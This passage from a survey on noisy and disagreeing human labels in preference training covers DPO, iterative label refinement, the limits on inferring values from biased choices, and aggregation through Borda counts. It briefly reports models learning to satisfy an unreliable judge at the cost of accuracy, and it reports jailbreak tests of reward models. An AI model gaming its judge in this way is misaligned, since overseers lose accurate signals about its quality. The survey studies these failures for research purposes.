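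*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that this kind of overfitting already occurs in practice. Discarding the labels that look wrong only partly helps, because it can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then does worse on hard questions. The paper's method therefore improves both the labels and the questions.

### Preference training with unreliable judges

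Ye and colleagues studied what happens when both stages of a chatbot's training rely on poor supervision. The model first imitates written answers, then learns from comparisons between answers, in this case using DPO. Small language models supplied both the answers and the comparisons for larger models. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe requests.

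After the first stage, the larger models outperformed the supervisors whose answers they had imitated, but stayed well below models trained on correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger models worse. It did help on the mathematics task when the comparisons were perfect.

When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a strong penalty for moving the model away from its starting point, because otherwise the model learned to satisfy the judge even when this made it less accurate. But a strong penalty also prevented the large changes required to undo the mistakes from the first stage.

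Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to repair the written answers:

1. Split the training answers into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Let each model write new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the judge prefers the new one. At most 15% of the answers change in a round.
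4. Train a fresh model on the revised answers, and repeat.

This beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model tested. The judge's comparisons were essential, since replacing answers without them lowered performance.

The test was repeated with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. Asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, one worker described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Label refinement again did better than DPO. However, the results most resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the judging was probably too easy to reveal much about mistakes that people share.

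Ye and colleagues expect the answers to improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. But on any kind of question where judges usually prefer the wrong answer, the same procedure will replace correct answers with wrong ones.

### Values and biases can produce the same behaviour

Could a cleverer learner work out from the judges' choices which ones were mistakes? Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved that it could not do so without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into choices and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

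π = p(R).

For any reward function R, some planner produces exactly the judge's observed policy π. A judge who picks long answers may value length, or may want accuracy and mistake length for effort. The judge may even want short answers and reliably choose against that wish. All three explanations predict the same choices. More data on those choices does not help, because π already specifies what the judge would do in every situation.

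The same problem appears with yes-or-no labels. Let q(x) be the share of judges who label example x as +. A rule that labels x as + fits the data if the noise rate there is 1 − q(x), and a rule that labels it as − fits if the noise rate is q(x). If the noise rate can take any value for each example, every rule fits, so ten kinds of example allow 2^10 = 1,024 rules. Requiring a noise rate below 1/2 everywhere leaves only the rule that follows the majority, unless the judges are evenly split on some kind of example. This assumption makes learning possible in Angluin and Laird's model, but we cannot confirm it from the labels.

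When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is not enough here. Three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, if an explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In the first, the person wants exactly what they do and chooses perfectly. In the second, they want the opposite and always choose as badly as possible. In the third, they want nothing and act from fixed habit. A realistic account, with human values and a list of human biases, probably needs a longer program.

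### Which assumptions and trusted labels are enough?

The theorem allows people to have any planner, so ruling out some planners can make the problem solvable. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) tested two assumptions in simple simulated worlds. One was that the person is close to rational. The other was that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks, can learn the person's biases from those tasks, and can expect the same biases in others. Learning the biases was sometimes more accurate than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

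Trusted labels provide information that the judges' choices do not. They are most useful on examples where two explanations predict different answers. Simplicia's example is a video game agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to teach the agent to collect it.

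Testing for a suspected bias can require only a small number of trusted labels. Suppose a developer thinks that judges prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, and asks experts to check pairs of this kind. If the judges are wrong on 60% of such pairs, checking 150 gives at least a 95% chance of finding them wrong on more than half the sample. If they are wrong on 80%, 17 pairs are enough.

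An unsuspected bias takes many more checks to find. If the affected pairs make up 1% of the data, the developer would have to check about 15,000 random pairs to collect 150 of them, and would still have to notice what they had in common. A language model can narrow the search. Chong and colleagues trained one on part of a dataset and ranked the remaining labels by how improbable they were under the model, which detected real errors considerably better than earlier methods. But the model often gave human mistakes as high a probability as correct labels, so the ranking will miss some of the errors that matter most.

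A developer who finds a bias still has to work out how much trusted data is needed to remove it, and the amount varied widely between the flaws that Egashira and colleagues planted in their verifiers. All of these remedies also need someone who can recognise the right answer. If experts get a question wrong too, their labels would only repeat the mistake.

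## Disagreement that is not error

The theory of noisy labels assumes that every example has one correct label, even if nobody knows what it is. Preference training relies on a similar assumption. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains, pooling many labels works if each one is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. Suppose 60% of judges choose response A and 40% choose B. At least three different situations could produce this result:

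- A is better, and each judge has a 40% chance of slipping.
- Of the judges, 60% want what A offers, 40% want what B offers, and nobody slips.
- The judges have no settled preference. They form one when asked, and it favours A 60% of the time.

If each judge sees the pair once, the data look the same in all three situations, even though the votes for B are errors only in the one where judges make slips. Adding more judges would make the estimate of the 60% more precise but would not show which situation produced it.

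### What a reward model learns from two groups

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it.

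Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it. For 60% of students, A is better by 1 point. For the other 40%, B is better by 10 points. If all the students vote for the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But averaged over all students, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points.

If the minority preferred B by only 1 point, the votes would be the same, but A would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use such comparisons to rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

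Treating the minority as noise makes the result more lopsided. A majority vote of five students favours A 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 students does so about 98% of the time. Robust DPO with a noise rate of 40% would treat every vote for B as a flipped label and widen the reward gap without limit. Dawid and Skene's method could rate the low-income students as poor judges. All three methods ignore that the votes for B come from one group, who are right about what they need.

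Random slips can help here, because people slip less when they care more. If each student's choices followed a Bradley–Terry model, the majority would choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost always choose B, so B would win 56% of comparisons. But if the majority preferred A by 2 points instead of 1, A would win 53% of the time, even though B would still be better by 2.8 points on average.

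Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who choose in this way and question whether standard methods satisfy them even on average. The best possible average benefit can exceed RLHF's by a factor that grows exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley–Terry model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyse RLHF with limits on the rewards and judge it more favourably, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

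### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the reward model's ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data, because the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, as in Xing's three-response example. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds for mixed judges too, given unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. They call the average win rate the *Borda count*, after Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule.

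Suppose the chatbot also produces answer C, which mentions the grant but explains it badly. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although A beats both other answers head to head and no student has changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both effects as known weaknesses of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other and can change its winner when similar options are added. Adding a poor copy of A instead would have strengthened A, so the ranking partly depends on which responses the developer happened to generate.

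The rule also rewards dishonest voting. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first.

On the other hand, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the Borda count tends to favour compromises that no group strongly opposes over responses with a narrow majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

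Developers can choose a different voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that the training loss determines the voting rule, and they design losses that approximate other rules. One of these is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, here A, B, C. Angluin and Laird used the same criterion to find the target rule. When no target exists, it is one voting rule among several, and the labels don't determine which is fairest.

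### Keeping a range of judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They trained models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. Ranking responses by the low end of their score distribution reduced the rate to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at predicting which response judges found more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

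A wide distribution of judgements can come from slips, different values or different instructions, and the distribution alone doesn't show which of these contributed. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to separate some of these causes by estimating each annotator's competence and identifying groups whose labels consistently diverge. The aim is to filter out careless answers without discarding a minority's view.

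*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a model that always gives the same answer cannot reflect a lack of consensus, and proposes that the model give each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. This makes sense for differences in taste, but not for common misconceptions like the one in Rafailov and colleagues' example.

### Preferences formed when someone asks

All these methods assume that the judges have preferences to combine. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the wording of the question can change the answer.

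Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference formed on the spot. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the figures do not measure how often raters change their minds.

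In the PluriHarms dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater scored two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

### The 18.6% of prompts that changed label

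Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known figure comes from a different test on PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme and called raters inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within themes relative to how much they varied within random sets of prompts. They then simulated votes by five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if at least three scored it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

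This percentage is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports 17 flips when only the more consistent half of raters voted and 11 when only the other half did. Seventeen flips is 11.3% of 150 prompts. The two counts add up to 18.7%, but the 11 flips come from removing the more consistent raters.

A larger problem is that this measure of inconsistency does not compare answers to the same question. A rater who scores every prompt about weapons near 90 and every prompt about privacy near 20 will have a low ratio. Another rater might give 5 to a history question about a weapon and 95 to a request to build one, and draw similar distinctions on other themes. This rater will have a ratio near 1 and look inconsistent, despite judging each request carefully.

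The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But the filter may instead have removed people with more permissive values, or people who pay more attention to detail. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, whose labels can flip with a small shift in scores. Still, the result shows that choosing which raters to count as reliable can change what a model learns is harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

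For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time, and many justified a choice they had not made. This could reflect poor memory as well as weak preferences, since participants could no longer see both responses. But it suggests that a plausible written reason is poor evidence of a settled preference.

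### Is there a right answer to find?

*Perspectivist* researchers treat differences between annotators as information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be valid. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that a correct label may not exist, either because the task is too vague or because reasonable people who understand it still differ. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data annotation and argue that majority voting silences minorities. They criticise treating annotators as "noisy sensors" of a single truth, and cite a study in which changing the members of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments.

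Fleisig and colleagues also acknowledge difficulties with this approach. Some annotators are careless, so a project that welcomes disagreement needs another way to check quality. A model usually has to give one answer, and most perspectivist studies still score models against majority labels. A developer also cannot simply sort annotators by demographic group, because in PluriHarms personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% with interactions between traits.

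Others defend a single target but do not equate it with people's first answers, as in Xing's definition of the true ranking. On this view, people can be wrong about their own preferences, and a developer should try to find out what they would endorse on reflection. *RLHS* (2025) takes a step in this direction by showing people a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate it, and reports that the resulting models serve users' interests better than models trained with standard RLHF. But two well-informed people may still want different things after reflection, and nobody can observe what people would want after unlimited reflection.

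Much of this dispute disappears if the question specifies whom the answer is for. "Is B the better answer?" may have no correct label, but "Is B better for this low-income student?" usually has one. In Angluin and Laird's terms, the student's income is a missing attribute of the example, and what looked like 40% noise goes away once the learner is given this attribute. This approach works for people with settled preferences and for systems that can adapt to each user. It does not determine what a system should do when everyone must receive the same answer.

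### How to tell the cases apart

A developer can distinguish the three cases by collecting more than one answer from each judge:

| Cause | Ask again later | Reword the question | Give more time or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Answers often change | Answers often change | Judges move towards one answer |
| Different values | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | The split remains |
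| No settled preference | Answers may change | Answers tend to follow the wording | Judges may settle, but not on the same answer |

Repeating questions gives a simple measure of stable differences. Let p_i be the probability that judge i chooses A on any one occasion, and suppose that the judge does not remember earlier answers. Then

(agreement with oneself) − (agreement with others) = 2 × Var(p_i),

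where the variance is taken across judges. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A, both agreement rates are 52% and the difference is zero. If 60% of judges always choose A and the rest always choose B, people agree with themselves 100% of the time and with others 52% of the time.

Real judges usually fall somewhere in between. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rated the same images again after five months. Their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found only 56 papers that report asking the same annotator twice, out of more than 80,000 in a large archive of language research.

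Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators about 5% of items a second time, which would add $250 to a $5,000 project with 10,000 labels. The 500 repeats would estimate the overall rate of self-agreement to within about four percentage points. With only 20 repeats for one annotator, the margin would be closer to 18 points, so the check could identify only someone who answers almost at random.

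In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached. One annotator had labelled a text about prices of 5 or 6 cents as supporting a claim about $5, but withdrew the label on review.

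The annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations, and agreement (α) rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so slips accounted for some of the variation, but most of it remained. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, which concerned language, so the share of variation due to slips may be different for value judgements.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with each annotator's own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Annotators with fixed but different views would be expected to agree more with themselves than with each other. Part of the improvement in their agreement may be due to chance, because the sample apparently included many texts on which their first scores had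 been far apart.

Repeating a question cannot show whether a judge disagrees because of different values or a stable misconception. Giving judges more information can help, provided the developer knows what they are missing. Judges may also interpret the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" can each answer consistently. To discover this, a developer has to ask the judges what they thought the question meant.
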